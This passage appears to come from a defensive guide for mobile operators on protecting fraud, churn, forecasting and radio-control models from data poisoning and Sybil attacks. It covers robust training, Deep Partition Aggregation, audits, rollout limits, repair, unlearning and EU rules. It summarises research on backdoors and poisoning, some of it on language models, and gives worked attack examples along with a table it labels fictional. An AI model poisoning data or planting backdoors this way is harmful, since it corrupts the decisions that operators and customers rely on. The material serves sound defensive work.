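Computer scientists call this use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that an attacker who can create identities freely can outnumber all the honest participants in a majority vote. The strength of a cap therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain many of the identities it counts. Accounts on a reporting app may cost almost nothing, SIM cards cost money, and contracts that require an identity document are harder still to obtain in bulk. Internet addresses are a poor choice. According to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015), allowing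 one account per address causes serious problems for people who share an address, yet fails against an attacker who controls a block of addresses.

An operator can also apply the cap to the dealer who sold the SIM or the person who pays for it. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) proposes FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning that gives less weight to participants whose contributions are suspiciously alike. A similar rule for SIMs might expose a farm that uses the same settings on every card, but it would also penalise smart meters, which legitimately behave alike.

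Caps can distort a demand forecast. If 5% of honest phones use 20 gigabytes a day and the rest use about 1, the average is about 2. Capping each phone at 5 gigabytes would lower the average to about 1.25, and the operator would build far too little capacity. For forecasts, it is better to use the cap only to decide which SIMs to investigate, and to keep their traffic in the data unless the investigation finds something wrong.

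The operator should also track who supplied each record throughout training. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that merging all sources and applying a robust training method to the pool is not enough to make learning robust. Robust learning is possible as long as an attacker has manipulated fewer than half of the sources, but the method has to use information about which source supplied each record.

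### Discounting suspicious records during training

A trimmed loss, one of the robust training methods that NIST lists, leaves out the records that the model fits worst. Engineers train a model, set aside a fixed share of the records with the largest errors, retrain on the rest, and repeat until the selection stops changing. In the earlier forecasting example, a cell carried 100 Mbit/s on 40 days and 130 Mbit/s on the ten days when an attacker added traffic, which raised the mean to 106 Mbit/s. The attacked days differ from that mean by 24 Mbit/s and the others by 6 Mbit/s, so trimming 20% of the days removes all ten attacked days and returns the forecast to 100 Mbit/s, while trimming 10% removes only five of them and leaves the forecast at 103.3 Mbit/s.

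Trimming fails when false records are as common as true ones. In the congestion example, the attacker changed half of a cell's load records for one hour from 30% to 5%. The average of 17.5% is equally far from both values, so trimming by error size can't separate the false records from the true ones. Trimming also removes genuine peaks, which makes it unsuitable for planning at the 95th percentile.

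Neighbour-based correction changes a record's label when enough of the most similar records have the opposite label. For example, a program might change a SIM's label if at least eight of its ten nearest neighbours have the opposite one. This can repair scattered flipped labels in a group where nearly every SIM is fraudulent. It does little in a group where only 60% are, because neighbours there have mixed labels even without an attack.

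Automatic relabelling can also make the data worse. In the earlier missed-fraud example, the operator caught 15 of 300 advanced SIM-box cards and labelled the other 285 legitimate by default. If those cards resemble one another, the program would relabel the 15 correct cases as legitimate too. It should therefore send suspicious labels to an investigator instead of changing them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) adds that cleaning methods often rely on rules of thumb, which have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

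Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, offers some protection against targeted poisoning. NIST warns that the technique may reduce accuracy.

### Rejecting data that makes the model worse

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, with messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The messages were correctly labeled as spam, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

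That 1% understates the attacker's influence. When attack mail made up 2% of messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A cap on the number of messages might not have stopped the attack, but a cap on words would have reduced its effect. Operators should likewise set caps in the unit the model learns from.

The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence measures how training on each message affects a spam filter's accuracy. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message being tested, then compares their results on 50 others. It does this with five random samples and averages the results. On average, each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more errors. A threshold between those figures caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary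 spam.

RONI failed against messages designed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, because the test messages did not reveal the damage. It would probably also miss an attack on one pattern of SIM-box calls if the test set contained no SIMs with that pattern. It is also slow, since every record needs at least five extra training runs. An operator with millions of records could instead test batches of records, such as all the accounts from one dealer.

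### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that guarantees some decisions against a calculated number of false records. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has four steps:

1. The operator chooses how many models to train, for example 15.
2. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation on a record's contents, assigns each record to one of 15 groups. Adding or removing other records does not change the assignment.
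3. Engineers train one model on each group. They fix the random settings, so that the same data always produces the same model.
4. All 15 models judge each new case, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose 11 models vote to block a SIM and four vote to allow it. If an attacker changes any three votes, blocking still wins by at least 8 to 7, but changing four could reverse the result. The number of votes that can safely change is half the difference between the totals, (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5, rounded down to 3.

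The number of records behind those three votes depends on what the attacker does:

- **Adding or deleting a record** changes one group and therefore at most one vote. The decision is safe against any three additions or deletions.
- **Altering a record** can change two votes, because its new contents may put it in a different group. The decision is safe against one altered record, but two could change four votes.
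- **Flipping a label** changes at most one vote if the hash ignores labels. The decision is then safe against any three flips.

This guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one false record is enough to change a model's vote. Even if 15 models vote unanimously, the result is guaranteed to stay the same only when an attacker adds seven records or fewer, whereas the attacker in the first fraud example added 61.

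Operators could get more protection from DPA by grouping records by contributor instead of individually. If the hash uses each record's contents, 1,000 fake accounts from one dealer will spread across all 15 groups, about 67 in each, and could influence every vote. Hashing the dealer's identity instead puts all 1,000 in one group, where they can change only one vote. The 11-to-4 decision is then safe against any three dishonest dealers, however many accounts each opens, but not against a gang that works through many dealers.

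In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the guarantee for records that depend on one another. This version holds only if poisoning one item cannot change which group another item joins. A related method trains each model on a different period, which limits the effect of a short attack. For a forecast, the operator could take the median of the 15 predictions instead of a vote.

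### What the tests of DPA found

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues tested DPA as a defence for mobile networks in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (August 2026), but they used CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs mentioned earlier, and no telecommunications data. With 15 models, accuracy stayed near 80%. Poisoning caused mistakes on the images the attacker targeted less than 1% of the time at poisoning rates up to 15%, but 28% of the time at a rate of 40%.

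Fifteen per cent of the 50,000 training images is 7,500, about a thousand times what the guarantee covers, so the good result depended on the attack used. Wang and Feizi's *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested a much smaller attack on 1.28 million images, with a black square as the backdoor trigger. With 32 poisoned images, a 16-model version of DPA cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 23%. With 384, or 0.03% of the data, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, almost as often as against a single model.

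DPA can also give strong protection beyond what it guarantees. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to tune a small language model. The attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against a single model, and at most 3% of the time against 20 models that voted. These results vary too much to predict how DPA would perform on an operator's own data, so operators should test it against the attacks they consider most likely.

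Using more models strengthens the best possible guarantee but leaves each model with less data. When Losada and colleagues increased the number from 15 to 500, accuracy fell to about 50% and energy use rose by more than 200 watt-hours, or over 10%. The extra energy costs about four cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the loss of accuracy is a much stronger reason to avoid using 500 models. The researchers did not compare these figures with the energy needed to train a single undefended model, so they measured the energy added by using more models, not the energy added by the whole defence.

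Each model can be smaller because it learns from less data. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrow models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model. But the 16 models took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took 15. The slower classification hardly matters for a fraud model that scores SIMs once a day, but it could rule out DPA for an xApp that has to act within milliseconds.

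Fraud labels are scarce, which limits how many groups the training data can be divided into. If an operator has 680 confirmed fraudulent SIMs, 15 groups would get about 45 each, while 500 groups would get one or two. When Gosch and colleagues divided the labels in Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset, among 80 models, accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. Dividing a graph's connections causes a similar problem, so a detector that looks for gangs in call records could lose the links it needs.

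Wang and Feizi suggest a way to choose the number of models with little computation. If one model trained on a fifteenth of the data is accurate enough, an ensemble of 15 probably will be too. A small number of models may be sufficient. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many flipped labels each model could withstand, instead of assuming that one flip is always enough to compromise it. On CIFAR-10, this gave ten models a median guarantee 26.5% higher than that of 1,000 models under the older calculation, though the result applies to an idealised type of very wide neural network.

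### Using a random audit to find missed fraud

None of these training methods can recover the correct labels when most labels in a group are wrong, as they are for well-disguised SIM boxes. To find such errors, the operator has to investigate a random sample of the SIMs its model did not flag.

Suppose the operator found 680 fraudulent SIMs last month and has 100,000 unflagged SIMs of a similar type. Investigators check 2,000 of these at random and find that eight are fraudulent:

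- missed share = 8 / 2,000 = 0.4%
- estimated missed SIMs = 0.4% × 100,000 = 400
- estimated recall = 680 / (680 + 400) = 63%

Because the estimate rests on only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 170 to 790 missed SIMs, so recall could be between 46% and 80%. A sample four times as large would roughly halve that interval. Even if the investigators had found no fraud, as many as 150 fraudulent SIMs could plausibly have gone undetected.

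At half an hour per case, this audit would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. The operator can make better use of that time by sampling risky groups more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. If investigators check one in ten SIMs in a risky group, each fraud they find there counts as ten. The operator needs to apply the same weights when training on these labels, or the model will overestimate how common that kind of fraud is.

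An audit can go wrong if investigators rely on the same calling patterns as the model, because both will miss a well-disguised SIM. They need other evidence, such as the network delays that SigN measures. A program should choose the cases so that a bribed investigator cannot leave out protected SIMs. A second person should recheck some of the verdicts.

### Control groups and delayed labels

For churn models, a control group serves the same purpose as an audit. Suppose 10,000 similar customers each have a 20% chance of leaving, and an offer would halve that chance. The operator withholds the offer from 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and about 200 leave instead of 100. At $300 in lost profit per customer, the control group costs $30,000, minus what the operator saves by not making those offers.

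In return, the operator learns the underlying risk to within about 2.5 percentage points. A control group of 500 would halve the cost and widen the margin to 3.5 points. If the next model learns risk from the control group, it will keep predicting about 20%, so the operator won't withdraw offers that are working. The group loses its value if its members phone to cancel and receive discounts anyway, so the operator has to record and allow for those discounts.

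Some labels become reliable only with time. An operator could wait 90 days before it treats an unflagged SIM as legitimate, which leaves time for unpaid bills, complaints and investigations of dealers to reveal problems. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the past three months, including how honest customers behave on a new tariff. It is safer to hold back confirmed fraud labels for the same period and use temporary rules against new fraud, because a model given only the fraud from recent months could learn that recent behaviour is a sign of fraud. Waiting doesn't help with a SIM box that nobody ever reports, so audits remain necessary.

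### Controlling label changes and user reports

In the earlier score-band example, an attacker needed to flip 101 fraud labels to unblock 1,000 SIMs. Requiring two people to approve any bulk change would make this harder for one dishonest employee. The rule should count changes over a month, by employee and by group of similar SIMs, because someone could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting the 101 changes into small batches. It should also cover whitelists and successful appeals, which change labels less visibly.

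The extra approval takes staff time and delays genuine corrections. It fails if the second person approves everything without looking, or if a gang bribes both people, which a profitable one could afford at the prices the former SIM-box operator described. Careless approval is less likely if the second person investigates a few randomly chosen cases from each batch. A program can also assign reviewers at random so that a gang does not know whom to bribe.

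User reports need a separate rule. Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger a penalty directly. The operator should first assess whether the reports are authentic and then combine them with other evidence. For example, twenty complaints about a clinic's number could prompt an investigation, but the operator should not block the number or label it as spam on that basis alone. It could block the number if call records also showed thousands of very short calls to people who had no connection with the clinic.

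This gives real spammers more time to make calls, and the checking takes staff time. The 2015 survey of social networks reports that Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, employed 14 people full-time to check accounts that users had reported as fake. An operator can reduce the work by automatically rejecting reports that do not match any call and giving priority to numbers that are still making many calls. Attackers can exploit those priorities, so investigators should also check some cases at random.

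### Building a golden dataset

Once engineers have trained a new model, the first release rule is to test it on the golden dataset of attacks and normal cases mentioned earlier, which should represent the system's real work. Test calls and random audits can supply the fraud examples. Engineers should not train a model on this dataset, because the model could then pass the test by memorising the examples.

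The operator should set a pass mark for the whole test set and for each important group within it, such as each known pattern of SIM-box calls. Otherwise, good results on common cases can hide a failure on a rare pattern. Requiring every answer to be correct would reject useful models, but the operator can require perfect results on a few critical cases, such as never blocking a hospital's main number.

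A release test needs enough fraud examples to detect a skewed model reliably. In the earlier fraud example, skewing lowered recall from 90% to 78%. Suppose the operator tests each model on 50 fraudulent SIMs and rejects it if it misses ten or more. This rule would wrongly reject about 2% of healthy models and catch the skewed one only 69% of the time. Testing on 200 fraudulent SIMs and rejecting models with 30 or more misses would catch the skewed model about 99% of the time, with a similar false alarm rate.

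A golden dataset becomes outdated as tariffs, phones and fraud methods change. If it contains only old kinds of SIM box, a model skewed to ignore a new kind would pass the test. A good model might also fail because it had correctly learned that some old warning signs no longer indicate fraud. The operator therefore has to keep investigating fraud so that it can add newly verified cases and remove outdated ones.

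An attacker who knows what is in the test dataset can skew the model on patterns the dataset leaves out. Staff could leak the examples, and an insider could add false ones. The operator should let only a few people see the dataset, require two of them to approve changes, and keep part of it hidden from the engineers who build the model. Even without an attacker, engineers who see the score after every attempt may gradually tune the model to the test.

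### Comparing a new model with earlier ones

Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic. The total number of changed decisions is of little use by itself. In the score-band example, the skewed model changes 1,000 decisions among a million SIMs, only 0.1%, which could look like a normal update. Breaking the changes down by group and direction would make the problem obvious, because all 1,000 are in one narrow group and go from "block" to "allow".

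Comparing a new model with the previous one fails if the previous model is already skewed. For example, if an operator accepts any model that changes no more than 1% of decisions, an attacker could shift 0.9% each month and every new model would pass. After a year, the model could differ from the original on more than 10% of decisions.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a gradual attack of this kind using traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector learned normal traffic patterns from the previous week and usually missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks. After the attacker added junk traffic and increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection rose to 50%.

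Slow poisoning does not always work so well. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an attacker needed more poisoned samples than there were original training samples to make an autoencoder-based detector accept one of the larger false signals. An operator should test its own model before assuming it is as resistant.

To catch gradual changes, the operator can also compare each new model with an older one whose training data it has thoroughly checked. Staff have to find out why the two models differ, as they do with the fixed baseline in a drift test. If no trustworthy older model exists, the operator has to rely on the golden dataset and fresh audits.

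### Shadow running, staged rollout and limits on actions

In shadow running, which Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new model receives live data and the operator records its decisions without acting on them. This lets staff catch some errors before customers notice them. In the congestion example, the log would show the skewed rApp's decision to switch off the capacity cell at 9 every night. Staff could then work out that the coverage cell couldn't carry all the extra traffic.

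Shadow running requires computing power for two models and delays the release. It does not show how customers, fraudsters or other network software would react to the new decisions. Fraudulent SIMs that the new model misses may also go unnoticed, because nobody knows yet that they are fraudulent. And if an attacker is still falsifying the live data, a bad decision can look sensible in the log.

A staged rollout first tests a model's real effects on a small share of cells or customers. The operator chooses them at random, compares them with the rest, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. This limits early damage but can easily miss a local attack. If skewing affects one cell in 1,000, a first stage of ten cells has a 1% chance of including an affected cell. The operator should therefore add the cells and groups that its exposure assessment identified as easiest to skew. Each stage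 must also last long enough for errors to appear, which may take an evening for congestion but months for churn.

Some errors will still get through, so the operator needs limits that the model cannot override. In the congestion example, a separate rule could stop the model from switching off a cell unless its neighbours have enough spare capacity. For spam blocking, the operator could allow 20 automatic blocks a day in any group of similar numbers and send the rest to a person for review. In the earlier example where false reports led a model to block 200 numbers, this limit would have held back 180 of those blocks on the first day.

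The limits must use data that the attacker cannot falsify. Even then, an attacker who knows the limits can stay just below them. They can also hinder the response to an emergency, such as a sudden wave of spam from thousands of numbers, so a named person should be able to raise them temporarily. Limits on blocking do not help when a skewed fraud model fails to block fraudulent SIMs. To address this, the operator could require approval before a new model allows a large group of SIMs that the old one would have blocked.

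## Detecting a skewed model, repairing it and proving the safeguards work

A skewed model can pass every release test, so operators also need to monitor each model in service. Because overall figures can hide a local attack, operators need to look for errors concentrated in one area, tariff or dealer, and for gaps between the model's results and an independent measurement.

| Model | Possible signs of skewing | Independent comparison |
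|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Congestion, failed handovers or sleeping cells cluster in one area or around one supplier's equipment, while KPIs look normal | Download tests from the operator's own probes |
| Demand forecasting | Forecasts for a few cells keep missing in the same direction | Billed traffic and the number of SIMs that produced it |
| Fraud detection | Alerts fall for one calling pattern, tariff or dealer | Test calls and random audits |
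| Churn prediction | One dealer's customers look unusually risky or unusually loyal | Departures from the control group that gets no offers |

A fall in fraud alerts could mean less fraud, which is why the last column matters. Suppose test calls expose 100 SIM-box cards every month, and the detector had already flagged 80 of them in May but only 60 in June, after a new release. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 500 times. However, if fraudsters deliberately let test calls expose crude SIMs, the share already flagged could stay high while the detector misses everything else, so the operator also needs random audits.

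The direction of forecast errors is more informative than their size. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, 14 days of errors in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 8,000. Real errors on successive days resemble each other, so such runs are more common than that, but a cluster of them still deserves investigation. This check misses an attacker who keeps sending real traffic, because the forecast matches the inflated demand and the error appears only when the traffic stops.

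Operators that train several models on separate parts of the data can also compare the models' outputs. OWASP suggests that if one model's output deviates from the others, someone may have manipulated its share of the data. This comparison becomes less effective as the attacker poisons more of the records.

### Telling an attack from drift or a broken feed

A software update that reports load in the wrong unit can skew a model as badly as an attacker can. To find the cause, the operator runs the skewed model and an older model, whose training data it has checked thoroughly, on recent cases with verified answers.

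| Older model | Current model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | False data, a broken feed or a feedback loop affected training |
| Wrong | Right | Conditions drifted, and retraining dealt with it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Drift that neither model has learned, evasion, or skewing that began before the older model |
| Right | Right | The live data are false or broken, or the fault lies outside the model |

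The first row leaves several possible causes, which the operator can separate in this order:

1. **Check the feed.** Look for missing records, duplicates and changes of format or software around the time the errors began. Then process the same raw records with the earlier software and retrain on a copy. If the errors disappear, the feed is the immediate cause, though someone should still find out who changed it and why.
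2. **Leave out one source at a time.** Retrain the copy without each dealer, supplier or group of cells in turn. If the errors disappear when one dealer's accounts are missing, investigate that dealer.
3. **Look for an innocent explanation in other evidence.** A new tariff should appear in the product catalogue, and a new housing estate should bring new customers as well as new traffic.
4. **Look for signs of intent.** Examples are label changes outside office hours, many accounts with the same payment details, and a person who profits from the model's errors.

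Sometimes the operator cannot tell the causes apart. Traffic from a SIM farm and traffic from a popular new app can produce identical records. Without a reliable log of retention offers, an attacker's false "stayed" labels look just like the results of successful offers.

In such cases, the operator should contain the problem as if it were an attack, because the first repair steps are the same either way. But it should not accuse anyone or punish customers on that assumption.

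### The repair sequence

1. Stop automatic retraining, so that the model's errors do not become its next training labels. Save the current model, its data and its logs as evidence.
2. Fall back to an earlier model that passes today's tests, or to simple rules. An operator could keep all cells awake, for example, which wastes electricity but avoids congestion.
3. Date the first bad data.
4. Quarantine the suspect records, along with everything else from the same source since that date.
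5. Retrain from a trusted snapshot, and put the new model through the usual release tests.
6. Recheck the decisions that the skewed model made.
7. Correct the harm, then close the route that the false data took.

The fallback has to reach every copy of the model. Mayhoub and colleagues describe the dApp, an emerging kind of application that runs on or near the base station and reacts in under 10 milliseconds. Replacing a model on the central platform would not change a copy running in a dApp.

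To find out when bad data first entered training, staff can run the saved models on the same verified cases and look for the earliest one that makes the error. If the error persisted once it appeared, they can search 12 monthly models in at most four tests by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affected a particular decision, can then help find the records responsible. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poisoned data and remove its effect from the model.

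The operator should start rechecking past decisions from its own decision log, because some customers will never complain. In the earlier example of false spam reports, the retrained model blocked 100 honest businesses that nobody had reported. The operator should restore their numbers, compensate them and remove the "spam" labels from its records so the next model doesn't learn the same mistake. Fraudsters may claim to be victims of the faulty model, so staff should check each case against call records before restoring service.

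To find fraud that the skewed model missed, the operator should rescore every SIM the model allowed and send the suspicious ones to investigators. If a skewed forecast led to equipment orders, the operator may still be able to postpone them. It cannot easily win back customers who left because their retention offers went to fake accounts.

### Why the latest backup may be contaminated

A backup preserves false records along with true ones. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that poisoned data may already have affected a model by the time anyone identifies the attack.

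Suppose an insider starts changing fraud labels on 10 March, the operator retrains on the first of each month, and staff notice the problem on 20 September. The six models from April to September were all trained on false labels, and every backup made since 10 March contains some. The last clean model dates from 1 March. If the operator keeps backups for only 90 days, it has no clean copy left.

Restoring the data from early March would also discard six months of honest records, including all the evidence on new kinds of fraud. It is better to start from the old snapshot, add later records from sources that have passed the checks, and use the change log to reverse the suspect labels. This requires a record of which data trained which model. OWASP recommends keeping such records with version numbers and hashes, but warns that they do not block anything until an organisation builds a check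 that reads them.

The earliest false record that staff find may not be the first one, so they should choose a somewhat older snapshot and test it on newly audited cases. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining on data that still contain unidentified poison can recreate the problem.

A partial clean-up may achieve nothing. In the earlier score-band example, 600 of 1,000 SIMs were fraudulent, and the operator blocked the band if at least half were labelled "fraud". If an attacker flips 300 of the 600 fraud labels and the operator finds and corrects 150, the share labelled "fraud" rises to 45% and the whole band stays unblocked. The operator would have to correct at least 200 labels to block it.

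### Whether unlearning can replace retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records, which could save time when retraining requires a lot of computing. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under generous conditions. They supplied each method with the exact list of poisoned records and allowed it up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tested an image classifier and a language model that classified film reviews, with between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data poisoned.

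No method consistently matched retraining without the poison, and results depended heavily on the attack. After one attack lowered the image classifier's general accuracy to 69.6%, continuing to train on the remaining data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But the same method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images, and two other methods reduced the classifier to random guessing.

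Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned records move a model further than the same number of ordinary records would, so a short correction may not bring it all the way back. They also move it in directions that clean records hardly affect, so more training on clean records does little to reverse the change.

The usual test of unlearning tries to infer whether a given record was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on it even though traces of the poison remained. An operator should therefore test whether the harmful decisions have stopped. *Position* (2026) also argues for judging unlearning by a model's behaviour, and reports that existing methods often fail to remove the effects of poisoning.

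Later methods have done better in some tests. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) estimates how corrupted data changed a model's weights and subtracts that change, without needing the original training data. On CIFAR-10, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 2%, but ordinary accuracy fell from about 95% to between 78% and 91%, depending on how much of the data was poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested label flipping as well as backdoors and found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner knew every poisoned record.

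Operators will rarely know every false record. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* defined the problem of repairing a model when its owner has found only a small part of the bad data. Schoepf and Foster's method for this problem lost 1.41% of accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it was based on. In the *Subtract the Corruption* tests, their method removed the backdoor and kept accuracy at 95% when 2% of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, but accuracy fell to 18% when 10% was poisoned. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods degrade rapidly when the owner has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

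None of these tests used telecommunications data. Most fraud, churn and forecasting models are much smaller than a large language model, so full retraining is practical, and it is more dependable. Operators that use Deep Partition Aggregation can avoid much of the retraining without any approximation. If all of a dishonest dealer's accounts are in one of 15 groups, they only have to retrain the model for that group.

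### Rehearsing an attack on an isolated copy

An operator can measure its safeguards by attacking a copy of its own model. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned a dataset, trained a model on it, ran the unlearning method and then measured what remained of the attack. A rehearsal can follow the same pattern, with the operator's whole repair procedure in place of unlearning:

1. Copy the training data, software and checks to machines that have no connection to live systems. Remove customers' identities from the copy.
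2. Train a model on the unaltered copy. This is the benchmark.
3. Insert known false records into one target group at several poisoning rates, including zero. Keep the list of false records from the staff who run the checks.
4. Run the data checks, training and release tests. Then replay later data day by day and note when an alarm goes off.
5. Carry out the repair and compare the result with the benchmark.
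6. Repeat each test with different random choices, then delete the poisoned data and models so that nobody can release them by mistake.

The false records should imitate what the attackers in the exposure assessment could realistically supply. At least one type should be new to the people who built the detectors.

The table shows the results an auditor could demand. **All its figures are fictional.** They describe a fraud model trained on a million SIMs, with a target group of 1,000. Recall is measured on that group only.

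| False records inserted | Recall without safeguards | Recall with safeguards | False records caught | Honest records wrongly flagged | Median time to alarm | Recall after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | – | 0.10% | No alarm in 90 days | – |
| 50 (0.005%) | 88% | 89% | 20% | 0.10% | No alarm in 90 days | – |
| 200 (0.02%) | 61% | 74% | 45% | 0.11% | 34 days | 87% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 12% | 86% | 95% | 0.12% | 3 days | 90% |

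In this invented example, the largest attack does the most damage to an unprotected model, but the safeguards catch nearly all of it. The attack with 200 records harms the protected model most and takes a month to detect. An auditor should therefore ask for tests at several attack rates and find the one that does the most harm with the safeguards running. The operator can then enter the loss of recall, time to alarm and repair time for that rate into the damage formula.

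More test runs give a more precise estimate of how often the safeguards miss an attack. If they raise the alarm in all 20 runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With alarms in all 60 of 60 runs, that limit falls to about 5%. The results should include runs that end without an alarm, because leaving them out would make detection look faster than it was. The auditor should also see the results by type of attack.

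### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the main binding rule that mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. Systems that keep learning after deployment must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs.

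These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical digital infrastructure and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A private operator's system that is already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Operators should take legal advice on whether a planned change to a retraining process would count as a significant design change.

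Most of the models discussed here will probably fall outside the high-risk category:

- **Radio control and forecasting.** AI for critical digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission, in draft guidelines, gives network optimisation and the prediction of network load as examples without a direct safety function.
- **Fraud detection.** A SIM-box detector does not fit any obvious high-risk category. A model that judges whether a person is creditworthy enough for a phone contract probably does. Systems intended solely to detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit-scoring category, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).
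- **Churn prediction.** The law firm adds that the credit-scoring category also excludes systems used exclusively for marketing, and a model that only chooses retention offers seems to fit no other category.

However, the amended Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. An operator whose energy-saving model could leave an area without emergency calls should therefore not rely on the "network optimisation" example alone. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment became law. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

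Official technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Products that also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meet certain conditions in it will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

In the EU, national laws implementing the NIS2 Directive also require operators to manage risks to their networks and information systems and to report significant incidents. An intruder who alters training data could cause an incident that the operator has to report, even though the directive contains no specific rules for training models.

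### What the standards and guidance recommend

Other documents address poisoning more directly but are voluntary or depend on contracts. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, describes attacks and the limits of known defences. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including some in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where data comes from, verifying its integrity and controlling access to it, and covers both drift and malicious changes.

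ETSI's standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI throughout its life. It covers monitoring for unexpected behaviour, including any caused by drift or poisoning, and the ability to restore a known good state. That makes it the most useful of these documents for the repair work above.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023. It has since worked on a standard for the robustness of AI in telecom networks, which is more relevant to skewing. Indian operators should ask the Centre whether the robustness standard is final and whether any licence condition refers to it.

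| Rule or guidance | Status | Operator models covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk AI from December 2027 or August 2028 | Credit scoring of individuals and safety components; probably few of the models discussed here |
| NIS2 Directive | Binding through national law | The systems that hold and run the models, without specific rules on training |
| O-RAN Alliance security requirements | Mandatory within the specifications; an operator enforces them through contracts | xApps, rApps and the platforms that run them, but not fraud or churn models |
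| NIST AI 100-2 | Advice | All |
| *AI Data Security* | Advice | All |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | All |
| Indian fairness and robustness standards | Fairness standard voluntary; check the status of the robustness standard | Fairness: decisions about customers, such as fraud blocks and offers. Robustness: AI in telecom networks |

An operator can make the advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. A contract could require the supplier to disclose its data sources, keep earlier versions of the model available and provide rehearsal results for each major release.
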